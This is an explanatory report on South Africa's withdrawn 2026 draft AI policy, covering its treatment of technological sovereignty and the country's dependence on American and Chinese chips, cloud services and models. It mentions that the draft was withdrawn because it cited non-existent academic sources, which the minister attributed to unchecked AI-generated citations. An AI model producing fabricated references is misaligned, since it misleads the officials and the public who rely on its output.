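# Technological sovereignty and dependence on US and Chinese infrastructure in South Africa's withdrawn draft AI policy

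## What happened to South Africa's draft AI policy, and what does technological sovereignty mean?

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) published an 86-page draft of what would have been the country's first national AI policy. The minister withdrew it sixteen days later because its reference list included academic articles that do not exist. The draft proposed several new bodies, including a National AI Commission, an AI Safety Institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI systems. It also raised South Africa's reliance on American and Chinese hardware for its AI, which remains an issue despite the withdrawal.

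That reliance is a problem of technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to choose, run and govern the technology it relies on without another state or a foreign firm being able to stop it or dictate terms. People use "technological sovereignty", "data sovereignty" and "digital sovereignty" loosely. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, remarked on how many definitions of digital sovereignty speakers had offered at GovTech 2026, a conference where the minister discussed the failed policy. The differences between the terms matter because they determine which remedies can work.

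### The AI stack, and three kinds of control

An AI service rests on several layers of other technology, which together make up the AI stack. Suppose a hospital in Johannesburg keeps its patients' records with a foreign-owned cloud company whose data centre is also in Johannesburg, and a doctor there uses an AI program to check a chest X-ray for tuberculosis. She is relying on:

- energy, to run the machines and cool them;
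- chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic (the capacity they add up to is known as compute);
- networks, which carry the X-ray from the ward to the data centre and the answer back;
- the data centre and the cloud, that is, the building full of servers and the software through which customers rent them, often from a "hyperscaler" such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which runs very large data centres worldwide;
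- a model, the trained system that turns an image into a finding;
- data, both this patient's X-ray and the thousands of others on which the developer trained the model;
- the application, which is the only part she sees.

If one layer fails, or its provider refuses service, everything that depends on it stops. The hospital could own its application outright and still lose the service because a provider at a lower layer closed an account.

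The X-ray is stored on a disk in Johannesburg, so the hospital has data residency, meaning the data is physically inside the country. The file loads faster and a South African inspector can visit the building, but data residency does not determine who can demand a copy.

Data sovereignty means control by a country's own law and institutions over data about its people and state, including who has the power to compel its handover. The X-ray falls under the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), South Africa's data protection law, but the cloud company's foreign parent is subject to the courts of its own country. If one of those courts can order the parent to produce a file that its subsidiary holds in Johannesburg, both countries have a legal claim on the X-ray and South Africa controls only its own. South Africa's claim may be contested too, and even a good statute is of limited use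 against a company that can successfully argue it is outside the jurisdiction. An opinion piece, GroundUp's *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, describes a legal struggle in which Google and Meta have told the Information Regulator that South African law does not apply to them, although both handle the personal data of millions of South Africans.

A country can have data sovereignty without technological sovereignty. Even if no foreign court could touch the hospital's record, the company could still suspend the hospital's account, double the price or retire the model, and its government could restrict the sale of replacement chips. The X-ray would be safe, but the hospital could lose the use of the program that reads it.

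If the hospital instead moves the record to a server in its own basement and runs an open-weight model there (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), it keeps residency and has much more control over the data. It also gains a fair amount of technological sovereignty, because no supplier can switch off its copy of the model. But the server's chips still came from abroad, and so will the next ones. Technological sovereignty is therefore a matter of degree and can differ at each layer of the technology. No country has all of it, and even the United States buys its most advanced chips largely from Taiwan.

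Benjamin Rosman, the computer scientist who now chairs the panel advising on the new policy, worries about the upper layers at least as much as the lower ones. In Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa's AI policy panel*, he said the major risk is that Africans "become only consumers of AI systems that are built elsewhere", for other societies and according to other people's priorities. On that view, a country could have ample computing power within its borders and still lack the skills and research to decide what runs on it.

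The foreword to the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' withdrawn *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) discussed data sovereignty and supercomputing separately. In it, the acting director-general listed data sovereignty with fairness and bias mitigation as part of the ethical governance of AI. A few paragraphs later, the foreword described supercomputing facilities as a way to help startups and small firms. A foreword is limited evidence of how a department thinks, but this arrangement suggests that the drafters saw data sovereignty mainly as a matter of rules and ethics, and hardware mainly as a matter of economic development.

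### From framework to withdrawal

The draft grew out of a shorter document, the National AI Policy Framework of August 2024, on which the department received 32 submissions. Microsoft and Huawei each sent one, according to GroundUp, whose contributor asked the minister for copies to judge how much influence companies had had. An American and a Chinese supplier therefore both commented early on a policy that would discuss dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. This is ordinary practice and doesn't prove influence. Judging their influence would require knowing what the companies asked for and whether the drafters gave it to them.

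Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026. The official notice also links the approval to a special sitting on 1 April, which explain.co.za's *Mzansi's draft AI policy is being reworked* (2026) counts as a second sign-off. The department published the draft in the *Government Gazette*, the state's official journal, on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to comment.

On 24 April the news site News24 reported that some of the research cited in the draft was fictitious. The department first played this down, saying that "minor referencing discrepancies" did not affect the policy's substance or direction. But on 26 April Solly Malatsi, the Minister of Communications and Digital Technologies, withdrew the draft. In the statement reproduced in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the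 draft's integrity. He thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

The formal withdrawal took longer. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, announced on 5 June that Cabinet had approved it (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) quotes the formal notice, published in a gazette dated 12 June, which states that the draft "is withdrawn in its entirety effective from the date of publication". That date most naturally means the date of the withdrawal notice. If so, the invitation to comment formally stood until 12 June, two days after the comment period ended.

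### How many references were false

News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) counts at least six fictitious references among the 67 listed at the end of the draft. Its reporters looked for each journal and article and wrote to editors. One cited periodical, the *AI Policy Journal*, appears not to exist. The *South African Journal of Philosophy* does exist, but its managing editor said it had never published the cited article, or anything by an author with the first-named author's surname. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, separately checked three references and found none of them.

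News24 said it could not establish the exact number of false references, so six is a minimum. ITWeb later presented six as a maximum, writing "as many as six" in its report on the department's investigation. DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) put the share at no less than 10% of the references to academic sources. Six out of 67 is 9%, but the two figures may well agree, because some of the 67 entries were submissions to government or other documents not presented as journal articles. If 60 or fewer entries were academic, six false ones would be at least 10%.

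The false references probably don't directly discredit what the draft said about foreign technology. News24 printed five of the invented titles, which concern regulation, legal frameworks, digital rights, ethics and social justice. None is about chips, cloud services or where data is kept. But Fourie said the error would now cast doubt on the whole document, and he was right to expect that, because if nobody checked whether the sources existed, readers can fairly wonder who checked the rest. The draft's claims about South Africa's infrastructure are good evidence of what the department was prepared to publish, but they need separate support before anyone treats them as fact.

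Malatsi has more or less conceded that oversight failed. The headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, comes from the minister's own explanation in September. The department suspended two officials as a precaution. By a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, it had traced where the false references may have entered the drafting process, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*.

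### What the withdrawal changed in law

The withdrawal changed very little, because a draft policy binds nobody and this one was especially tentative. In its explanatory note, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies called the draft "a work-in-progress" that indicated its current thinking, and said it had deliberately left much of the wording open. Even a final policy would not have put duties on companies by itself. The department planned to publish draft regulatory requirements separately, starting with AI uses that pose an unacceptable risk, and the law firm Michalsons had expected those by late 2026. The main effect of the withdrawal is to delay these regulations, which, unlike a policy, could have been binding.

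Malatsi's notice of 12 June withdrew only one government notice. *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, a bulletin from another law firm, Fasken, says the 2024 framework is "still firmly in place", though it too is guidance and not law. The National Policy on Data and Cloud, which the drafters listed among the policies that theirs would accompany, also remains. POPIA still applies to AI tools. The legal position of the Johannesburg hospital's X-ray did not change in April or June.

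Fasken also concluded that the direction of policy should not change much, because the framework survives and will shape the next draft. That is a reasonable default, but it may be less reliable for sovereignty than for other subjects, given who is now reviewing the text.

### The redraft

Rosman, who heads the Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery Institute at Wits University in Johannesburg, chairs the seven-member review panel. The other members are Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, Alison Gillwald of the think tank Research ICT Africa, the attorney Heather Irvine, Tshepo Feela, the advocate Lufuno Tshikalange, and Jabu Mtsweni of the CSIR, the state's scientific research council. The CSIR dates the appointment to 1 May 2026. The panel members are unpaid and serve in an advisory role.

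According to The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset, Malatsi calls expert panel*, the panel is to assess the withdrawn draft, identify its weaknesses, check its fit with the constitution and the country's strategic priorities, and recommend credible sources to replace the fictitious ones. The last task is a little odd, because it means keeping a claim and then looking for a source to support it, which is close to how the problem arose. Much depends on whether the panel is also willing to remove claims for which it finds no source. The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) has pressed for traceable evidence throughout, and its AI committee wants the framework to include safeguards for data governance and digital sovereignty.

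The timetable has slipped. In May, the department planned for the panel to review the draft in July, for drafting to run through September, and for Cabinet to approve the result in November or December. Public comment would open in January 2027, and the final policy would be ready by the end of the financial year in March. By the autumn, the draft itself was due to reach Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, reported an official saying that the public would not see the draft before that month. Cabinet approved the first draft in March 2026, so the false references will have delayed the policy by about a year even if nothing else goes wrong.

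Neither the department nor the panel appears to have announced that the team met its deadline of 30 November. In the week before the deadline, officials working on the redraft told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026; Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026). The committee was then considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. The officials' silence may strengthen the case for an Act, because Parliament would write it and, unlike a policy, it would bind companies directly.

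What the new text will do about sovereignty is unclear. Malatsi told the GovTech audience in September that he meant to have it before Cabinet by the end of the financial year, but his own position on digital sovereignty as a goal of the policy is hard to determine. In mid-November he joined President Cyril Ramaphosa's delegation to Silicon Valley, as Patel (2026) reported in *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*. Several of the companies the country depends on are based there, and the visit came a fortnight before his drafters' deadline. Rosman has been more forthcoming, though lately on other subjects. He told van Rooyen (2026), in *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*, that he expects AI to eliminate "ridiculous numbers of jobs", a problem that the policy cannot yet fully address. His earlier remarks about consumers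 and builders are the best available hint that the panel will want more on dependence than the first draft offered. But the panel only advises, and Cabinet will decide which of its proposals to keep.

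## What did the draft say about dependence on the United States and China?

The draft addressed South Africa's dependence on American and Chinese hardware in one sentence, on page 46 of 86, in a section on digital infrastructure. The sentence called for "plans to reduce the country's current hardware dependence on the US and China". No other sentence mentions China. On the same page, the department recommended using foreign cloud services and introduced the case against doing so as "a contrary view". TechCentral's report omitted that phrase, which made the department look more committed to reducing dependence than the draft supports.

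### What the infrastructure section recommended

The section (9.1.2, pages 45 to 48) lists "policy interventions" after some explanatory paragraphs. Under supercomputing, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies proposed national data centres linked in a national computing network. It also wanted to prioritise investments that build on "global cloud-based solutions" and partner with international cloud providers and regional supercomputing hubs. It said "offshore capabilities" would help with AI's heavy demand for energy and take some strain off local infrastructure.

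For the Johannesburg hospital, this could mean analysing chest X-rays in a data centre in Ireland. An Irish power station would supply the electricity, reducing demand on South Africa's grid. But the X-rays would leave the country, so the hospital would lose even data residency. The drafters did not say which work could go abroad and which should stay.

An indented bullet follows, giving "a contrary view" that using infrastructure abroad puts sensitive South African data at risk. It then calls for local infrastructure and "related data sovereignty measures", and ends with the sentence about the US and China, which mentions "their geopolitical rivalry" in brackets.

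It's hard to tell how far the department agreed with this bullet. It opens with "a contrary view is", which would normally introduce an objection to the department's own recommendation. But the sentence about the US and China is an instruction, in the same form as the proposals around it, so the department may have meant to do it. The indentation is weak evidence either way, because the drafters also indented the AI Safety Institute and the AI Regulatory Authority, which were among their main proposals. The drafters may have pasted in a comment from a submission or another department without deciding whether they agreed. This is a guess, but it would explain why the sentence starts by telling someone to "acknowledge" the dependence, as a reviewer's note might.

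Page 45 supports the more generous reading, at least for data. There the department itself said that foreign infrastructure raises a security problem and that domestic investment is "also needed, to ensure data sovereignty". So it wanted both foreign cloud services and domestic investment, and in both places it put foreign cloud services first. The two could fit together if sensitive data stayed in South Africa and everything else went abroad, but the drafters never made that distinction. Page 45 also doesn't mention who makes the hardware. The plan to depend less on American and Chinese equipment appears only in the bullet with the contrary view.

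That bullet treats two problems as one. The first is a matter of data sovereignty, because South African data may sit on infrastructure that foreigners control. The second is a matter of technological sovereignty, because the machines come from two rival countries, even when they are installed in Pretoria.

The draft mentioned geopolitics only once more, on page 34, where it said "geopolitical dynamics" were becoming more important and proposed stronger cybersecurity to protect AI infrastructure. Cybersecurity can keep intruders out of a data centre, but it doesn't help if a manufacturer stops selling chips to South Africa or the manufacturer's government forbids the sale.

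The department cited no evidence for the claim about hardware. The passage comes after the draft's last footnote (number 24, on page 21), so nothing links it to any entry in the reference list, fabricated or genuine. The proposals in the draft's six "strategic pillars" also lack citations, so the problem is not specific to hardware. The draft gave no figure for the dependence, which any plan to reduce it would have needed first. It also named no suppliers and did not show which public services rely on which country.

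### How press reports changed the passage

Anyone who read only TechCentral's report on the draft would think that the department had made up its mind. The report, by Nkosinathi Ndlovu, appeared on 15 April, five days after the draft was published, with the headline claim that the draft considered South Africa "too dependent" on the two countries. His quotation from page 46 omits the opening words "A contrary view is that" and starts with a capital R at "Reliance on foreign infrastructure". It replaces "Acknowledge" with an ellipsis and stops before the bracketed reference to geopolitical rivalry. Ndlovu also left out the recommendation to partner with international cloud providers.

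The journalist wrote that the draft contained a "candid acknowledgement" of a "strategic vulnerability". "Strategic vulnerability" is his own phrase, and so is "too dependent", although the headline puts it in quotation marks. Part of his account is accurate, because the department itself argued for domestic infrastructure on page 45. His analysis of how American and Chinese technology are splitting into separate ecosystems is more developed than anything in the draft, but it is his own and shouldn't count as evidence of what the government thought.

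A blog post by the company Beeble attributes the phrase to the government, stating that South Africa's policy "identifies this as a strategic vulnerability". CADE's *South Africa proposes AI policy with new oversight bodies and investment measures* is more balanced, since it reports both the proposed cloud partnerships and the concern about foreign infrastructure. However, it does not mention that the drafters presented the concern as a contrary view. It also attaches the concern about data security to American and Chinese "providers", whereas the drafters mentioned the two countries only in connection with hardware. The difference matters because a contract with an American cloud company might give an American court power over the data it stores, while an American-designed chip in a South African server does not do so by itself.

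### The other sovereignty provisions

Sovereignty came up in many other places, usually as an aim. On page 6 the department warned that without a national policy South Africa would be less able to safeguard its "rights, values, and sovereignty". These are the proposals that bear most directly on foreign dependence:

| Page | Proposal | What the drafters left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 46 | Regional "AI factories", described as decentralised hubs that would support "AI sovereignty" and local control of data | Number, location, owners, source of equipment |
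| 47 | Favourable energy terms for data centres based in South Africa | The terms, and whether foreign-owned centres would qualify |
| 47 | Long-term availability of critical minerals and rare earths | Which minerals, and how to secure them |
| 56 | South Africans' data sovereignty in public procurement | What a supplier would have to do |
| 56 | Cross-border data transfers that preserve security and sovereignty, through the National Policy on Data and Cloud | Which data could leave, and on what conditions |
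| 69 | Partnerships for a "federated" African cloud, which would share AI resources across the continent | Partner countries, cost, control |
| 75 | Local accountability standards for foreign AI providers | The standards |

Some of these proposals conflict with the infrastructure section or with each other. On page 46 the department wanted to send computing abroad to spare local infrastructure, and on page 47 it wanted to attract data centres with favourable energy terms. A government could do both, for instance by using foreign capacity until it had built enough power stations, but the drafters didn't propose such a sequence. The draft is also a little confusing about the AI factories, which are spread "throughout South Africa" on page 46 but grouped with African data platforms on page 63 as a way to promote the continent's sovereignty.

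With its minerals proposal, the department wanted to ensure that South Africa would have the materials it needs "for the AI age". It did not suggest using the country's own minerals to bargain.

The draft's main aim for cross-border data was to "facilitate" transfers, while preventing what the department called the "perpetuation of colonial-era data extraction practices". Afriwise's *Speak Now or Forever Hold Your Peace*, a legal commentary on the draft, acknowledges that this language has political appeal but argues that it should be turned into working legal mechanisms. It points to two that Europe already uses. An adequacy framework allows data to flow to countries whose laws protect it well enough, and standard contractual clauses are ready-made terms that the sender and the foreign recipient both sign. POPIA has its own rules for such transfers, and the drafters could have said how AI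 providers should apply them.

The plans for open data make extraction harder to prevent. On page 51, the department proposed treating non-private data as a public good, and the same paragraph extends this to "local personal data" because of its value as market intelligence. Page 66 adds a proposal to release large public datasets for training AI models. Neither passage limits use of the data to South African developers. A foreign company could presumably train a model on it and sell that model back to South Africa, which is close to what the drafters said they wanted to prevent. Open data also benefits local startups and researchers, which is a reason to keep it open, but the department needed to say what would distinguish sharing from extraction.

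On page 49, the department also promised "technology neutrality", meaning that the policy would not prescribe "specific technologies or service providers". This rule is sensible for a document meant to last and protects the state from officials who favour a particular vendor, but it is awkward for a government that wants to buy less from the United States and China. The department could have required that any public system be able to move to another supplier, wherever the first one came from, and still kept its promise, but telling public bodies to avoid American or Chinese equipment would have broken it. The drafters did not discuss this conflict, and on page 69 they wrote that government "would rely on private and public entities (locally and abroad)" to develop and use AI systems.

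### Budgets, deadlines and responsibility

The draft had no budget for reducing dependence on foreign hardware. Page 23 listed data centres and supercomputing among the things the government would fund, but gave no amount. The draft also set no thresholds, such as a minimum share of state computing to keep in the country or a maximum share to buy from one supplier.

The closest thing to a deadline is the timetable on page 3, where the department planned to secure funding in the 2026/27 financial year and complete all "outstanding policy interventions" in 2027/28. Read literally, that would have included the hardware plan, the Ethics Board, the superfund, the AI curriculum for schools and everything else in the draft still to be done.

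No institution was responsible for the plan. Pages 24 to 26 of the draft set out the roles of seven existing bodies and seven new ones. The science department would fund AI research infrastructure, and the Industrial Development Corporation, a state-owned lender, would invest in industrial AI projects. None of the fourteen bodies had the task of tracking where the country's hardware comes from or finding alternatives.

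A defender of the draft could say that all this was to come later. The explanatory note says the wording was deliberately open-ended, and the conclusion on page 78 requires each sector to set measurable targets, with responsible institutions and "a linked budget". Sector targets work well enough for AI in hospitals or on farms but less well for hardware, because a health department that can choose between cloud suppliers still has little influence over who makes the chips in their servers. One of the planned working groups, on infrastructure, might have taken on the problem, but the drafters did not give it that task.

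The draft was more specific about other subjects than about hardware. It modelled the compensation fund on the Road Accident Fund, the startup accelerators on Singapore's and the innovation grants on a Canadian scheme, but the hardware plan had no such model. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) made a related complaint that the draft gave local AI developers limited guidance on how the state would support work on models, compute and infrastructure. The firm added that the draft's ambitions depended on infrastructure that South Africa has yet to build.

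The redraft may leave even more to the sectors. *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the government now intends to provide guidelines and let sectors write their own AI strategies. Unless the guidelines deal with hardware directly, there could again be nobody in charge of it.

### Did the draft lack data sovereignty requirements?

Three days before the withdrawal, the AI law researcher Nathan-Ross Adams (2026) accused the department of wasting a strong bargaining position in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused*. His argument rests largely on South Africa's minerals and data-centre market, but he also made claims about the draft's text that are easy to check.

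Adams wrote that the draft had "no data sovereignty requirements". He is right if a requirement is a rule that a supplier could break. Page 56 describes data sovereignty in public procurement as "essential", and page 54 directs the government to prioritise South African data ownership when it deals with outside vendors, but a company could not work out from either sentence where to store a file or whom to refuse access. The proposal on foreign providers comes closest to a requirement because it begins with the word "require", but it concerns accountability, and the standards did not exist yet. The draft does, however, include data sovereignty as an aim in at least half a dozen places.

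His other complaints about missing terms are accurate. He found no minimum conditions for investment by hyperscalers, and the draft offers only "collaboration mechanisms" with them, on page 48. He also found no technology transfer conditions that would oblige foreign investors to pass on know-how. The draft gives a state agency the job of facilitating technology transfer, but as part of helping South African inventions reach the market. Finally, he found no way for the government to find out how much computing capacity operates in the country. The department wanted to raise South Africa's "national computing power index", but it did not define the index or propose that anyone report the figures needed to calculate it.

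Adams instead wanted foreign investments in computing infrastructure above R500 million (about $30 million) to meet mandatory minimum terms, and operators above a certain size to report their capacity. Drawing on a framework called *Governing Through the Cloud*, he also wanted cloud companies to keep records of how customers use their infrastructure, check that those customers comply with safety standards and cut off any that don't. South Africa might not be able to get companies to accept such terms. But a company could tell whether the R500 million rule applied to it, which it could not do with the draft's own provisions.

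### The "OPTION" items

Adams was less accurate about the proposals that the drafters had labelled "OPTION". He compared South Africa's position to a physical lever, with the country's platinum deposits as the fulcrum and the draft policy as the arm. The unresolved options were "where force would be applied". That suggests that they were choices about what to demand from foreign technology companies. There are five of them, four on page 62 and one on page 74:

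- regulation by broad principles instead of prescriptive rules;
- "guardrails", which would set boundaries for technological change in a country short of resources;
- a "Just AI" approach, focused on redressing inequality through fair access to AI;
- legislation in sectors where it is appropriate;
- licences for deploying high-risk AI applications.

The first three are styles of regulation, and none mentions foreign suppliers. The first would have worked against Adams, because mandatory minimum terms are prescriptive rules.

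Adams has a better case with legislation. The drafters wrote that a law could regulate organisations at the applications, model and infrastructure levels. Terms for cloud companies would belong at the infrastructure level. But the drafters' stated priority was to protect people at the applications level, where AI most affects their safety and rights. Parliament could have put infrastructure first, and Adams could reasonably have asked for this in the consultation.

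Licensing could also be a source of pressure, since whoever grants a licence can attach conditions to it. The hospital's X-ray program would probably have needed a licence, but the cloud company hosting it would not have, unless the regulator had made the location or ownership of the servers a condition of approving the program, which the drafters did not suggest.

Two of the five options could have become bargaining tools if rewritten, but resolving them as they stood would have produced no demands on Microsoft or Huawei. Adams also warned that the options would become fixed policy choices once public comment closed on 10 June, but this overstates the deadline's effect. The department still had to finalise the policy after receiving comments, and it had described the draft as a point of departure. The draft's withdrawal has since made the warning moot.

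### The silence of the 2024 framework

The draft covered dependence only thinly, but it improved on its predecessor, the National AI Policy Framework. In November 2024, Timcke, Schroeder and Haller of Research ICT Africa found in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* that the framework fell short on geopolitics and overlooked the control that a few firms, mostly in the US, Europe and China, have over hardware and infrastructure. They also mentioned major powers' efforts to bring production home and a possible conflict over Taiwan. They recommended securing long-term access to hardware through trade agreements.

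The text of the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) bears them out. Its section on digital infrastructure consists of an aim and two bullets, one on building supercomputers and one on investing in 4G, 5G and fibre. The prose names no foreign supplier and does not discuss cloud services, chips, sovereignty or the rivalry between the US and China. It describes other countries as competitors to keep up with and sources of standards to follow, but does not consider that they might also be the only places to buy the equipment.

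By April 2026 the department had added the sentence on hardware, the paragraph on geopolitics and all the proposals in the table above. The drafters did not explain the change, and the draft's reference list includes no submission from Research ICT Africa, so it is unclear whether the critics prompted it. The drafters also did not adopt the proposed remedy. On page 70 they planned to review trade and investment agreements to open new markets and attract investment, but they did not mention securing a supply of chips.

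The withdrawal has reversed this modest progress. The government's latest published statement of its approach to AI is again the 2024 framework, which doesn't address the subject. Research ICT Africa may get another chance to change that, since Alison Gillwald, who works there, is on the panel reviewing the draft.

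## How dependent is South Africa on American and Chinese technology, and what are the risks?

South Africa depends mainly on American companies for AI chips and cloud services, on China's Huawei for much of its telecom network, and on both countries for AI models. Chips are the hardest to replace, because South Africa makes none and very few countries can, while models are the easiest, because anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it. The country is probably most exposed in the cloud, because a cloud company can see its customers' data, stop their service and change their prices, whereas a chip maker can do little to a chip it has already sold. The withdrawn draft, however, named the US and China only in connection with hardware.

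### Who supplies each layer

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that AI developers use, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. AMD is its main American rival, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative. Few South African organisations buy such chips. They rent time on a cloud company's chips instead, so the number that reach the country depends largely on what cloud companies in Seattle or Shenzhen decide. Gibson reported for IT-Online that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in March 2025 that South Africa was getting more than its share of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that power AI. He may be right, but he was promoting an investment at the time, and the draft proposed no way for the government to count the chips.

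Telecom networks rely more on Chinese technology. *China's rising clouds* (Cline, 2025) describes how Huawei supplied core network equipment, base stations and fibre routes for decades before it sold cloud services. In July, Huawei (2026) launched a platform in Johannesburg that lets businesses run their office networks from the cloud. Operators can also buy from Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, so telecom equipment is the one hardware layer with large suppliers outside the US and China. However, replacing the equipment already on thousands of masts would be slow and expensive. Some of South Africa's international traffic travels on Equiano, a subsea cable Google built to link Portugal with South Africa and several countries in between. Google Cloud connects its Johannesburg data centres to the cable.

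Four American companies have cloud regions in South Africa, meaning clusters of data centres that serve local customers. Amazon opened one in Cape Town in 2020 and said in 2023 that it would invest about R30 billion more by 2029. Google and Oracle are in Johannesburg, and Microsoft is in both cities.

Microsoft (2025) announced that it would spend R5.4 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure by the end of 2027, on top of R20.4 billion over the previous three years. Data Center Dynamics put the two sums at about $299 million and $1.13 billion. Unless Microsoft has other spending planned, its annual investment will fall by more than two-thirds, from R6.8 billion over those three years to about R1.9 billion over the following 34 months, although commentators usually cite the new money as a sign of acceleration.

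The main Chinese provider is Huawei. Adams wrote that it has three data centres in the country. The company's own statements nearly confirm this, but Huawei claims three "availability zones", each of which is one or more data centres with separate power and cooling, so that a failure in one zone spares the others. The third was about to open in July 2022, according to IT News Africa's *Huawei South Africa to Invest $5.8-Million in SMEs* (2022), and the company still counted three in 2025, in ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud showcases cloud, AI technology leadership*. But in February 2025 its press office counted only six data centres in all of Africa, four of them new zones in Egypt and Nigeria, in a release carried by ITWeb as *Huawei Cloud expands footprint to lead new era of African digitisation* (2025). That leaves two for South Africa, the number TechSmart (2025) gave. Two of the zones may share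 a site, or Huawei may have miscounted, so it is safer to say that the company has three zones.

In an article it wrote for TechCentral (2025), Huawei cited the research firm Gartner in describing itself as South Africa's third-largest cloud provider by revenue. Its customers include the state-owned Passenger Rail Agency of South Africa, which is building a "smart railway" system with Huawei. Another Chinese platform, Alibaba's cloud, has been available since 2023 through BCX, a South African IT company that bills in rand.

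Data-centre buildings may also have foreign owners. The American company Digital Realty has owned a majority of Teraco, one of South Africa's largest data-centre operators, since 2022. A South African firm that keeps its own servers at Teraco avoids the hyperscalers but still rents space from an American-controlled company.

The American developers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their most advanced models without releasing the weights, while Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. In *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, Criddle (2026) reported Microsoft's finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had sped up the adoption of AI, particularly in the global south, because its R1 model was cheap and easy to get. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in alarming the US government, but the finding is plausible.

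### Huawei's DeepSeek bundle

Huawei sells DeepSeek's models with its own cloud and storage. Most accounts of this come from one October 2025 Bloomberg article by Saritha Rai, Loni Prinsloo and Helen Nyambura. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Surge in Africa Reveals China's AI Power Grab* reproduces the article's opening. Harrison Li, chief solutions architect for Huawei Cloud in sub-Saharan Africa, told a group of African technology executives in Nairobi that DeepSeek could match OpenAI for a fraction of the cost and on cheaper hardware.

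Adams reported that the offer was cheaper "in some cases by more than 90%". This number probably comes from a comparison of model prices. ADF Magazine (2025), which the US military's Africa Command publishes, drew on the Bloomberg report and said DeepSeek charges companies about 94% less than ChatGPT to process requests and answers. That figure covers only the use of the model, which is one part of the bundle. For example, a hospital might pay R100,000 a month for an AI service, with R30,000 for the model and the rest for storage, hosting and support. A 94% cut in the model's price would save it R28,200, or 28% of the bill. Huawei may discount the rest too, but the 94% figure doesn't show that.

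The bundle is on sale in South Africa. Huawei promoted it at a workshop in Johannesburg in May 2025 and, in a press release published by ITWeb as *Huawei Cloud + DeepSeek set to transform SA organisations* (2025), claimed significant interest from local organisations. Interest at a sales event is weak evidence of use, and the examples of actual users in ADF Magazine are Kenyan. The Bloomberg account is better evidence of what Huawei is trying to do in Africa than of how much South Africans have bought.

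How much data South African users of DeepSeek's models expose depends on how they run them. If they use DeepSeek's own app, their questions go to servers in China. ADF Magazine's warning that the Chinese government can access chat histories and locations applies here. If they use a DeepSeek model on Huawei's cloud in Johannesburg, their data can stay in the country, but a Chinese company runs the machines. If they download the model's weights to their own server, neither DeepSeek nor Huawei needs to receive any of their data. The magazine did not distinguish between these options, which made the cheapest and safest way to use a Chinese model look as risky as the app.

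Quansah (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was optimistic that DeepSeek had shown powerful AI could be affordable, which would spread it more fairly. The Bloomberg reporters, quoted on Tseng's blog, were more suspicious, and described the Chinese strategy as a long-term bid for customers, soft power and data rather than immediate profit. These views can both be right, because people still get a free model even if the supplier gives it away to sell cloud services.

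### What South Africa has of its own

The CSIR runs the state's main computing facility for researchers, the Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town. Dell built the centre's Lengau cluster with Intel processors, so the hardware is American, but a South African institution decides who uses it. When Lengau opened in 2016, it performed about one quadrillion calculations a second on a standard test. It was a capable machine for weather models and chemistry, but ten-year-old hardware of this kind is of little use for training large AI models.

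In October 2026, while the CSIR was warning of a gap in AI computing, Finland offered to help South African researchers use LUMI, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers. *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported the offer, and the headline of *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer* (Whitehead, 2026) adds that there is no deal yet. LUMI scored about 380 quadrillion on the same test as Lengau, so even a small share of its time would matter. According to the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, the countries in the consortium behind LUMI have national shares, and researchers elsewhere in the EU, or in countries associated with its Horizon 2020 research programme, can apply for time. South Africa belongs to neither group, so it would need a separate arrangement.

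LUMI would give researchers a computing service from a supplier outside the US and China, but the machine runs on American AMD chips. Its successor, LUMI-AI, will too, although a French state-owned company is building it with European cooling and interconnects (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). South Africa is unlikely to avoid American processors if six European countries and the EU can't do so in a €388 million machine.

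The most important commercial facility is the "AI factory" that Cassava Technologies, a pan-African group founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in March 2025. Cassava planned to equip it with Nvidia chips, starting in South Africa and later expanding to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Companies that rent compute from Cassava no longer need Microsoft or Amazon for it, but both they and Cassava still depend on Nvidia.

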